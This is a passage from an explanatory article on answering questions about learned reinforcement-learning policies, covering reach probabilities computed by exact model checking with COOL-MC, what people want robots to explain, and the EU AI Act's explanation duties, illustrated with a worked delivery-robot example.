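# Answering people's questions about learned reinforcement-learning policies: reachability, failure conditions and goals

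## What is a learned policy, and what counts as explaining it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number indicating how good the result was. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to control robots and to play Go, Dota and Atari games. They have also tried it in simulation on medical tasks, such as ordering blood platelets and choosing treatment for patients with sepsis.

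Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. For a very small task, the rule fits in a table. For larger tasks, it is usually a neural network, a long calculation with many constants, called weights, that are set by training. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained such a network to decide how many platelets a blood bank should order each day. The network is small, with three hidden layers of 256 units and about 140,000 weights, but a blood bank manager could not tell from reading these weights when the stock might run out.

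An agent's developers, operators and auditors, and the people it affects, want to know whether it can reach a certain state, when it fails, or what it is trying to achieve. Researchers often call these people stakeholders. Explaining a policy means giving them answers that they can understand and that are true of the agent.

### The basic terms, on a delivery robot

A robot has to bring a parcel from its starting point S to a dock D. A shortcut leads in one move to a narrow passage N. Each attempt to get through the passage brings the robot to the dock with probability 0.8, leaves it in the passage with probability 0.1, and jams it permanently (state J) with probability 0.1. A corridor always leads to the dock but takes five moves from S. A charger K is one move from S. The designers set rewards of +10 for a delivery, −1 for every move or attempt, and −5 for a jam. After training, the robot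 takes the shortcut.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, defines a state as a complete description of the situation. The robot's state is its position and whether it is jammed, which gives nine states: S, N, D, J, K and the four squares of the corridor between S and D. Many agents see less than the full state, and what they see is called an observation. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives the example of a maze where the same view of a door could come from many places, each of which may need a different action. The delivery robot, by contrast, always knows where it is.

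The states, the actions, the probabilities of what follows each action and the rewards form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In the passage, a fifth attempt is therefore as likely to succeed as the first. If each attempt drained the battery and this changed the odds, the designers would have to add the battery's charge to the state.

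A rollout is one recorded run of the policy, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Three rollouts cover 98% of what the robot does:

| Rollout | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| S, N, D | 0.8 | −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 |
| S, N, J | 0.1 | −1 − 1 − 5 = −7 |
| S, N, N, D | 0.08 | −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7 |

In many tasks, later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start. The robot's rewards are not discounted.

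The expected return is the average over all possible rollouts, each weighted by its probability. The robot may stay in the passage for any number of attempts, so the list of rollouts never ends, but there is a short way to the answer. Write V(N) for the expected return from the passage onwards. One attempt costs 1, and with probability 0.1 the robot is back where it was:

V(N) = −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.1 × V(N)

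This gives V(N) = 6.5 / 0.9, or about 7.22. The move from S to N subtracts another 1, so the expected return from S is about 6.22.

An action value is the expected return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. At S, the shortcut has an action value of about 6.22. Following the corridor to its end yields 10 − 5 = 5, and a trip to the charger takes a move and earns nothing. The shortcut is the best choice by the designers' own numbers, even though about one run in nine ends in a jam. An unwelcome outcome therefore doesn't prove that the training went wrong.

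### Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. It describes what would follow from the shortcut and what would follow from the corridor, and is silent on which the robot will take. Once the policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains, and the result is the induced Markov chain. For the robot it is very small:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
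| S | N | 1 |
| N | D | 0.8 |
| N | N | 0.1 |
| N | J | 0.1 |

Once the robot reaches D or J, it stays there; such states are called absorbing. No run under this policy enters the corridor squares or the charger, though they still exist in the building and in the MDP.

Some policies draw their action at random, with set probabilities. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, gives the general definition for this case:

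P(s, s′) = sum over all actions a of π(a | s) × Tr(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. A robot that took the shortcut nine times in ten and the corridor otherwise would go from S to N with probability 0.9 and to the first corridor square with probability 0.1. Many networks turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action at least a tiny chance. If the agent samples from those probabilities, almost every state remains in the chain, so it becomes more useful to ask how likely a state is than whether it can be reached.

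Building the chain for a neural network is mostly routine. COOL-MC, the program Gross used for the platelets, starts in the initial state and runs the network to get its action. It adds every state that can follow, with its probability, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more to add. It then passes the chain to a model checker, a program that analyzes a model exhaustively to compute whether it satisfies a stated property, or with what probability. The chain Gross built to study shortages has 5,209 states, compared with 1,684,220 in the platelet MDP.

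The size of the reduction depends on the task. In a second case, Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, found that all 717 states of the model stayed reachable because patients' conditions vary so much by chance. Only the number of transitions fell, from 112,821 to 35,045.

The chain has exactly one probability measure over the runs from a given state, as *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024), a paper on testing such agents, sets out. The question "How likely is a jam?" therefore has one correct answer. To build the chain, someone must know the transition probabilities, and the policy must depend only on the current state. For an agent with a memory, the modeller has to write the relevant history into the state, which makes the model larger. Where no such model exists, people have to collect rollouts and count how often the event occurs.

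### Environment, behaviour and inner computation

A question about an agent may concern any of three things, and the answers come from different places.

"Is there a way to the dock without any risk of a jam?" is a question about the environment. The answer is yes, by the corridor, for every robot in the building, whatever its policy. "Will this robot jam?" is about the policy's behaviour, and the answer depends on both the robot's choices and the passage. "Which inputs make the network choose the shortcut?" is about the computation inside the network. Two networks could have identical induced chains and send the robot down the same route every time, even if one used a camera image and the other a map coordinate.

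*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the decision sequence, the algorithm and the environment as objects of explanation. Its term "algorithm" is broader because it also includes the agent's learning method.

The sepsis study shows all three in one case. Gross used a benchmark that other researchers had built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. He first looked for facts about the environment that no treatment policy could change. The best possible policy gives a survival probability of 0.8751, and the worst gives 0.633. Under any policy, at least 52.7% of the modelled patients pass through a state of low blood pressure.

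Gross then built the chain for a trained network and found a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible. This result is less surprising because the network was first trained to imitate an optimal policy that the model checker had computed.

The look inside the network gave a different impression. Gross removed the inputs one at a time and measured the change in survival, and also shuffled each input's values to see how often the chosen treatment changed. By the shuffling test, the amount of intravenous fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. The network may have picked up a habit of continuing or adjusting the last dose, with little regard to how the patient's organs are doing. Within the model the habit costs nothing, since survival is already at its maximum. It could matter for patients whom the model represents badly, and neither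 the score nor the chain would have brought it to light. (The benchmark's makers warn against using it to guide medical practice.)

Separating the environment from the policy's behaviour also helps to identify the cause of a bad outcome. In the sepsis model, about 12.5% of patients die under the learned policy, and no other policy would do better. In the platelet model, the learned policy has a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps, compared with about 3 in 10 billion for a policy computed directly from the full MDP. Nearly all of that risk therefore comes from the learned policy, and better training could remove it.

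### Why weights and heat maps do not answer "can it get stuck?"

Suppose the robot's makers publish every weight of its network. A patient reader could work out the action in any given state, but the chance of a jam is a property of the passage and isn't in the published weights. If the building's owner widened the passage so that nothing could jam in it, the answer would change from yes to no even though the weights stayed the same.

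Complexity is only part of the problem. The robot's policy, "at S, take the shortcut", is short and easy to read, but someone who does not know the passage could not predict a jam from it. To answer the question, one has to combine the policy with the environment and follow the consequences over several steps.

Heat maps, or saliency maps, have the same gap. For agents whose input is an image, they mark the pixels that matter most for the choice of action. One common way to make them is to blur each small patch of the image in turn, run the network again and score the patch by how much the output changes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reproduces a heat map for the game Ms. Pac-Man at a moment when the agent moves right, and it highlights Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right. A viewer can reasonably conclude that those pills influenced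 the move, but cannot tell from the map whether a ghost will corner Ms. Pac-Man ten moves later.

Baier and colleagues point out that scoring the inputs of a policy network may show what influenced one action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent would deal with what follows. Such methods can still be useful, and a check of the inputs exposed the dosing habit in the sepsis network. But they explain the network's computation, so they don't answer questions about behaviour, such as whether the agent will get stuck.

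### One decision, one run or the whole policy

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation deals with one decision. For example, the robot took the shortcut at S because the shortcut's action value was 6.22, while the corridor's was 5. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for instance as a set of rules or as a graph that groups similar states and shows how the agent moves between the groups.

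Approaches also differ in when explanation comes in. Some researchers build an agent that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree that chooses actions through a series of yes-or-no tests. Others leave the network unchanged and explain it after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. A common post-hoc method is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the network. This model is a different policy, so what is true of it may be false of the original.

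Saulières reviews more than 250 papers, with 2024 as the last year of selection, and sorts them by what they explain and how:

| What the method explains | Works | Most common approach |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 176 | readable policies: 54 works build one directly, 34 imitate a network |
| One action | 90 | importance of the inputs, most often by saliency maps |
| A sequence of steps | 13 | comparison with a run in which the agent acts differently |

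The small number in the last row stands out because getting stuck happens over a run. Saulières suspects that the field inherited its priorities from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier makes one decision at a time, so researchers could explain only a single decision or the whole model. The counts understate the interest in behaviour over time, since 13 of the policy-level works summarise an agent by showing selected stretches of its runs, and some action-level works describe expected future states. Evaluation is also limited, as only 55 of the 238 papers that fall squarely within the field tested their method in a user study.

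The survey mentions model checking only among "related domains", next to planning. Saulières thinks it deserves more attention from people who explain agents, and proposes that they check for more than good performance, such as whether the agent ever takes an action the user considers dangerous or costly, or enters certain regions of the state space.

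## What do people want to know about an agent's behaviour?

Saulières's counts show what researchers have chosen to explain, which may differ from what people would ask. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 participants household robots at work and collected the questions they wanted to ask the robots. The public dataset contains 1,893 questions.

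### Questions for household robots

The researchers prepared 22 scenarios. Fifteen were videos, about 35 seconds long on average, of robots doing things like folding laundry, cooking shrimp or making a bed. The other seven were written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out, and a few of these included a failure, such as a broken plate. Each participant saw four or five videos and two reports. After each one, they wrote questions that would require the robot to explain its behaviour, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer them.

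Wachowiak derived 12 categories with 70 subcategories from the questions themselves. A second person sorted 96 of the questions and agreed with the first sorting in 79% of cases.

| Category | Share | A question from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | What temperature did you cook the food at? |
| Capabilities | 12.6% | Can you do that faster? |
| Performance | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? |
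| Why | 9.8% | Why did you bump into the bed? |
| State of the environment | 8.1% | What items do we have to make a meal? |
| Time | 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? |
| How the robot knows | 6.4% | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? |
| Mental state | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |
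| How the robot decided | 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How do you see the objects around you? |

The most common questions are about plain facts, and people could answer many of them from a good log of the run. Questions about getting stuck or failing are mostly in the "potential issues" category. Of the 118 questions in that category, 77 are what-ifs and 37 ask how the robot ensures it works correctly. At most four directly ask whether a certain problem can arise, such as whether the robot ever misplaces things. Only 16 questions in the whole dataset ask what goal the robot was pursuing, and these are filed under execution details.

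Rare questions can still matter a great deal to the people who ask them. Participants rated questions about potential issues most important, at 4.01 on average, followed by questions about how the robot knows things, at about 3.95. Why-questions averaged 3.58, and only questions about the robot's mental state scored lower, at 3.53. These averages come from a statistical model that accounts for some people giving higher ratings overall.

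The gap between potential issues and why-questions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007), but it is less than half a point, and no category scored below 3.5. Participants also rated only the questions they had thought of themselves, so the 4.01 for potential issues comes from people who had already thought of a possible problem. The gap is not a reason for robots to leave why-questions unanswered. One participant wanted to be able to find the tools next time and asked why the robot had put them where it did, which is a why-question used for prediction. In 28% of the why-questions, people named something the robot could have done instead, such as asking before it threw away the milk.

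Experience with robots seems to change what people ask. The 76 participants who rated their experience at 3 or less out of 7 asked about execution details in 23.3% of their questions and about the state of the environment in 9.8%, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for the other 24. The more experienced group asked more about potential issues (by 4.6 percentage points) and about how the robot makes decisions (by 3.5 points). The exact differences are uncertain because that group was so small, and "experienced" is relative, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot.

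People's questions also depend on what they have already seen. Participants asked about execution details in 36% of their questions after reading a text report, but in 16% after watching a video, where they could see those details. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that someone working next to a robot may ask questions like those about the videos, while a supervisor who returns after the job is done may ask questions more like those about the text reports.

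The dataset covers only housework, and the participants were paid online volunteers who saw each robot do a given task once. Most of the scenarios went smoothly. People who have lived with a robot for months, or who are standing beside one that has just failed, may ask other things. In some of the videos, a person was steering the robot remotely and may have been cropped out in editing. Questions about how that robot decided what to do would have been about the operator's decisions.

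### Who asks, and what do they have to decide?

Wachowiak's participants all imagined themselves as users. Other people ask because they have a decision to make, and that decision determines which answer is useful. The delivery robot, which jams in about one run in nine, illustrates how the useful answers differ.

A developer has to decide what to change. As the shortcut is the best choice under the present rewards, more training with them would achieve nothing. If a jam costs p points instead of 5, the shortcut's action value at S is

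−1 + (7 − 0.1p) / 0.9

and this falls to 5, the value of the corridor, when p is 16. A developer who wants the robot to use the corridor must therefore set the penalty above 16 or close the shortcut.

An operator has to decide while the robot is running whether to take over. Every attempt at the passage carries the same 10% risk of a jam, so the operator gets no warning, and after a jam it is too late to intervene. The operator can only help by sending the robot down the corridor while it is still at S, and so needs an explanation before it leaves.

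Auditors and regulators have to decide whether to approve the robot, so they need a figure that covers all runs and can be compared with a limit. If the limit were one jam in 20 deliveries, this robot would fail. A demonstration could easily mislead them, since the probability of ten runs in a row without a jam is (8/9)¹⁰, or about 31%.

People affected by the robot may care most about a single run. Someone whose medicine is stuck in the passage has to decide whether to complain, and would want to know that the corridor route would certainly have brought it to the dock. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes a similar view of automated decisions about credit, insurance or jobs, and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge them effectively.

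IEEE 7001, the engineering association IEEE's standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, also distinguishes between groups of people. StandICT.eu's *IEEE* summarises the standard with the example of a care robot, whose user should quickly understand what it might do in different circumstances and be able to ask why it has just done something unexpected. The standard provides for accident investigators too, who need records that have to be planned for before an accident. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars whose simple recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong, but not why.

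### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these needs into duties for "high-risk" systems, regardless of how those systems learned. A system can be high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, with examples in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires a third party to assess that product.

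Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) must supply instructions to the organisation that uses it (the deployer). These must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, and any known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps the deployer interpret the output. For a learned policy, meeting these requirements comes close to explaining when it fails. The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and it will be hard to meet all four criteria for an agent with thousands of reachable states.

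Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the operators who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override it or stop it in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the depth of explanation an operator receives will depend on the case.

People affected by a decision have a narrower right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. They can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. A person refused a loan could invoke it,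 but the person waiting for the parcel could not. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right's practical effect may be limited, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

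The regulation takes machinery, which can include robots, out of the Act's direct high-risk rules, although the National Law Review lists machinery among the products with the 2028 deadline. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a law firm's overview, also says that machinery is removed from those rules. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation already requires third-party assessment of some safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, according to a summary by the European Parliament. A policy would probably count as a safety component if it decides when to brake for a pedestrian, but not if it only picks the faster route.

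The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so it is unclear what an affected person can demand until then.

The EU's AI Office has since gained the power to order certain operators to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. This power covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It would rarely apply to a robot's controller, but it could apply to a platform's recommendation system.

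### Turning a question into a quantity

None of these rules prescribes how to compute an answer. For that, someone has to turn the everyday question into a query, which is a question in a form that a program can answer. Even "How likely is it to get stuck?" leaves room for interpretation:

- If "stuck" means permanently jammed, the answer for the delivery robot is about 11%.
- If it means needing more than one attempt at the passage, the answer is 10%.
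- If it means still being in the passage after three attempts, the answer is 0.1%.

Wachowiak and colleagues also found some questions ambiguous when they sorted them. One participant asked whether the robot could tell them if they were low on forks, which could be a question about the robot's abilities or a request to check the forks. The researchers suggest that future studies also ask participants for an example of a satisfactory answer. A program that answers questions about a policy could similarly show the user how it interpreted a question before computing an answer.

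The answer also depends on what the person has access to. Rollouts let them estimate an answer, but cannot prove that a rare event never happens. With a simulator, they can also start the agent in a chosen state, make it take a different action or change its surroundings. With a model of the environment, they can get exact answers, as long as they can also run the policy.

Answering questions about a network's computation requires access to its weights and the intermediate values it computes. Saulières distinguishes between methods made for a specific type of policy, such as one kind of network, and methods that treat the agent as a black box. An outside auditor whom the maker allows to run the agent but not to inspect its network can use only black-box methods.

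Wachowiak and colleagues point out that robot makers must decide in advance what to record, because this limits which questions a robot can answer. A robot can answer questions about its surroundings only if it has stored what it observed. To answer questions about its capabilities, it needs a list of them or a way to predict whether it could do a new task. Without such data, a language model answering on the robot's behalf may make up an answer.

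The table applies this to the delivery robot. The first row is there because questions about what the robot did were the most common in the dataset.

| Everyday question | Quantity that answers it | Answer for the delivery robot | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | The states and actions of one run | For example: shortcut, one attempt, dock | One rollout |
| Can it get there? | The probability that the agent, following its policy, ever enters the state; "can" means more than zero | Jam: about 11%. Charger: 0 | Rollouts for an estimate; a model of the environment for an exact figure or a proof of "never" |
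| When does it fail? | The probability of failure from each state, and the states where it exceeds a chosen limit | About 11% from S and from the passage | A simulator that can start in any state, or a model of the environment |
| What is it after? | The goals or rewards under which its choices would be the best ones | With the other rewards known, its choice fits any jam penalty below 16 | Rollouts from varied situations and knowledge of the alternatives; the network's insides to look for a stored goal |
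| Why not the other way? | The difference in expected return between the two actions, and in what each leads to | 6.22 for the shortcut, 5 for the corridor, which never jams | A simulator that can force the other action, or a model of the environment |
| What if? | Any of the quantities above, computed again after a change to the state, the environment or the policy | If attempts jammed with probability 0.05 and succeeded with 0.85, about 5.6% of runs would end in a jam | A simulator or a model that the person can alter |

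## Can the agent reach a given state, and how likely is it?

"Can the robot get to the charger?" can mean whether the building's layout allows it or whether this robot will ever go there. The layout does allow it, because the charger is one move from the start. But this robot always takes the shortcut, so it will never reach the charger. People rarely specify which question they mean, and the answer to one can mislead someone who meant the other.

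### Three meanings of "reach"

A state is reachable in the environment if some sequence of actions can lead to it, even if the agent would never choose those actions. It is reachable under the policy if the agent's choices, combined with chance, can lead there. The reach probability is the probability that a run under the policy ever enters the state; for the charger, it is 0.

To compute a reach probability, write x(s) for the chance of ever entering the target from state s. In the target itself, x is 1. In states from which the target is out of reach, x is 0. Everywhere else, x is the average over the states that can come next, weighted by their probabilities:

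x(s) = sum over all states s′ of P(s, s′) × x(s′)

With the dock as the target, this gives x(N) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × x(N) + 0.1 × 0 for the passage. The last term is for the jam, from which the robot cannot reach the dock. The solution is x(N) = 0.8 / 0.9 = 8/9. The chance from S is the same because the shortcut always leads to the passage. With the jam as the target, the result is 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9.

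A program has to find the states with x = 0 before it solves the equations. Under this policy, for instance, the robot can't reach the charger from S or N. This step depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so someone who doesn't know whether attempts jam 10% or 20% of the time can still be sure that the robot never visits the charger.

For questions about the environment, the program uses the action with the highest x in each state instead of the policy's action. The result is the highest probability that any policy can achieve. Using the action with the lowest x gives the lowest probability.

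| Event | This robot | Lowest under any policy | Highest under any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ever reaches the dock | 8/9 | 0 | 1 |
| It ever jams | 1/9 | 0 | 1/9 |
| It ever visits the charger | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It reaches the dock within three moves | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| It reaches the dock without entering the passage | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An event is possible in the environment if the last column is above 0. The table also shows that the robot's policy has the highest possible risk of jamming, and that taking the corridor would remove the risk entirely. But the corridor takes five moves, so if the parcel has to arrive within three, no policy does better than the robot's.

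### Why a good score does not answer the question

The robot's expected return of 6.22 tells us little about jams, because it combines deliveries, moves and jams into one number from which we can't recover the parts. If a jam subtracted 7 points instead of 5, the shortcut's expected return would be exactly 6, the same as the return from a safe corridor of four moves (10 − 4 = 6). A robot that jams in one run in nine on average would then have the same score as a robot that never jams.

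The share of states in which a policy acts optimally is also an unreliable guide to whether it will succeed. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), large language models wrote the weights of small networks, some of which drove a simulated taxi. In one test, the taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but had probability 0 of meeting this requirement. Its few mistakes must have been in states that the taxi could not avoid. When the taxi only had to complete two jobs, two networks succeeded with probability 1 despite choosing an optimal action in only 39% of the states, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome.

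### Exact checking, step by step

COOL-MC, which Gross and three colleagues presented in 2022, computes such probabilities exactly. The user supplies a model of the environment, the policy and a query. The model is in PRISM, a language in which each line gives a condition, an action and what can follow. The line for the robot's passage could look like this:

```
[attempt] place=N -> 0.8:(place'=D) + 0.1:(place'=N) + 0.1:(place'=J);
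```

For the delivery robot, COOL-MC then builds and checks the induced Markov chain as follows:

1. In the initial state S, it converts the state into the inputs that the network expects and runs the network, which returns "shortcut".
2. It adds only what can follow this action, which is N. The corridor and the charger would follow from other actions, so they stay out.
3. In N, the network returns "attempt", which adds D and J and a transition from N back to itself.
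4. It stops with four of the nine states, because nothing new can follow. In other tasks it can stop even sooner, when further states could not change the answer.
5. It passes the chain to the model checker Storm, which computes the answer to the query.

Queries are in a formal language, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In this language, F stands for "eventually" and U for "until":

| Query | Meaning | Answer for the robot |
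|---|---|---|
| P=? (F jam) | How likely is it that the robot ever jams? | 1/9 |
| P≤0.05 (F jam) | Is that probability at most 5%? | No |
| P=? (F≤3 dock) | How likely is it to reach the dock within three moves? | 0.88 |
| P=? (¬passage U dock) | How likely is it to stay out of the passage until it reaches the dock? | 0 |
| T=? (F (dock or jam)) | How many moves does a run take on average? | About 2.1 |

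An auditor whose limit is one jam in 20 deliveries would use the second query. The "until" query can express conditions on the path to a goal, whereas a reward can only penalise breaking them. Storm solves the equations numerically for the whole chain, so its answers contain a tiny rounding error but, unlike estimates from sample runs, don't depend on chance.

COOL-MC can also label the states it adds with information such as the action the policy takes there or the input that most influenced that action. Users can then use these labels in queries, for example to ask how likely the agent is ever to take a certain action.

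### What exact checks have found

A reach probability is easier to judge when compared with the best any policy could achieve. In the 2022 tests, Gross and colleagues trained a network to cross a frozen lake, where the agent moves as intended only a third of the time. The agent fell into the water with probability 0.18. Gross later computed that even the best policy reaches the goal with a probability of only 0.822, so nearly all of the risk comes from the slippery ice.

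The sepsis policy, too, already did as well as any policy could. Gross also used labels to examine what patients go through on the way. One label marked states in the top quarter of an organ failure score. The share of modelled patients who survive without ever entering such a state ranges from 29.9% under the worst possible policy to 46.7% under the best. Under any policy, at least 44.3% of patients enter one.

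Other labels recorded the treatment. The learned policy prescribes the maximum dose of fluids, without drugs to raise blood pressure, in 20.4% of the states, yet 54.1% of the patients receive it at some point. It prescribes the maximum dose of both in 2.8% of the states, and 10.3% of the patients receive that. Someone who only counted states would greatly underestimate how many patients get the most aggressive treatment. Gross also found that every patient passes through at least one state in which the previous fluid dose is the policy's most important input.

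Gross also trained a network to maintain three bridges over 20 years with a shared budget. Under this policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails was 3.55%, although another policy could reduce it to 0. The probability that a bridge ever falls into poor condition was 36.2%. Here, the chain for the failure query is much smaller than the full MDP, with 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions compared with 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions. The whole check took 51 seconds. The chain for the poor-condition query has only 5,174 states because COOL-MC can stop exploring a run once a bridge is in poor condition.

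The 3.55% holds for 20 years and should not be extended to longer periods. Gross fed the network a false date, so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years of the plan, and the failure probability rose to 7.5%. The network seems to have learned to save on maintenance near the end, when later failures no longer count. (Gross made up some of the deterioration rates, so the figures do not apply to real bridges.)

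The time limit matters for the blood bank as well. The learned policy has a 2.9% risk of a shortage within 200 steps. If the risk stayed constant, it would be about 25% over 2,000 steps and would approach certainty without a limit. For a system that runs indefinitely, it is therefore more useful to ask how likely a shortage is within a year than whether one will ever happen. Gross also computed a 1.1% probability of filling the storage completely within 200 steps, which can lead to waste, and the average time until the policy first places an order of a given size. The policy uses most order sizes early on and never uses several of the others.

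### Policies that act at random

For policies that draw their actions at random, the 2022 version of COOL-MC followed only the most likely action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead included every action with a probability above zero, and compared the results on three simple games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road; in Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall; and in Avoidance, an agent must keep away from two moving obstacles.

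| Event | Only the most likely actions | Actions drawn at random | Highest under any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

In Crazy Climber, the same network never collides if it always takes its most likely action, but is certain to collide if it draws actions at random from its policy. The query has no time limit, so a small chance of a bad move at each step may have added up to certainty. A developer who tests the agent the first way and deploys it the second way could approve an agent that is certain to crash.

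The last column comes from checking the whole MDP without a policy. A reader relying on it would think the chicken in Freeway always gets across, but the trained agent fails three times in ten. These figures describe the environment, so they apply to the agent only when the environment leaves it no choice.

Including all actions takes a lot of computation. The Crazy Climber chain grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states, as many as the full MDP has, and the time needed rose from about two and a half minutes to 22.

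### What exact checking requires

The answers are exact for the model, which may differ from the real environment. If attempts in the real passage jammed with probability 0.2 and succeeded with probability 0.7, the chance of a jam would be 2/9, twice the computed figure. The transition probabilities in the sepsis model come from patient records of 2001 to 2012, and treatment has changed since. Similarly, Gross notes that for policies that run on quantum computers, the chain is exact if the policy was trained under the modelled noise, but only an idealised approximation if it was trained on physical hardware, whose noise is not fully known.

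Many environments are also too large. The 2022 paper includes a task in which an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, each of the three can be on any of 100 squares, which makes 100³, or a million, combinations. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP, which has 118.6 million transitions. The chain for a trained policy has 29.3 million, and Storm could check it, but slightly larger grids were already too much for the laptop with 8 GB of memory:

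| Grid | States in the chain | Time to build the chain | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes | Failed |

The program spends most of its time building the chain, since it has to run the network once for every state. A computer with more memory would raise the limit only slightly, because adding a third obstacle to the 10 × 10 grid would multiply the number of states by 100, a problem researchers call the state-space explosion.

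COOL-MC also requires discrete states and actions, so a modeller has to divide continuous quantities, such as a position or a dose, into steps, which loses the detail within each step.

### Estimating from rollouts

If there is no model, or the model is too large to analyze, people can run the policy many times and count how often an event occurs. The number of runs they need depends on the precision they want, not on the number of states. If the event occurs in k of n runs, its estimated probability is k/n, with a margin of error of about 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many runs. For the robot's jams, 100 runs give a margin of about 6 percentage points, and 10,000 runs give about 0.6.

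One jam is enough to prove that the robot can jam. If testers see none, a jam may still be possible, but they can put an upper limit on its probability. If each run has probability p of a jam, the probability of n runs in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Testers who see no jam in n runs can therefore use 3/n as an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, which is called the rule of three. If p were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 sets of n runs would be free of jams.

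Twenty runs without a jam give an upper bound of 15% on the risk of a jam, which is above the robot's real risk of 11%. This robot would get through twenty runs without a jam about 9.5% of the time, or (8/9)²⁰. The auditor with a limit of one jam in 20 deliveries would need to see about 60 runs without a jam, and this robot would pass that test only about once in a thousand tries.

Counting how often an event happens across runs is impractical when the event is very rare. Storm computed from the model that the best platelet policy has a shortage risk of about 3 in 10 billion. Supporting that figure with runs alone would take about 10 billion runs without a single shortage.

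The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, start the way real runs do and use the same policy in the same environment. If testers always place the parcel at the same spot, their runs don't cover deliveries from elsewhere. A run stopped after 200 steps also gives no information about later steps.

### Learning the prediction

An agent can also learn reach probabilities from experience with the method it uses to learn action values. For the jam, the program keeps an estimate x(s) for each state and corrects it after every move from s to s′:

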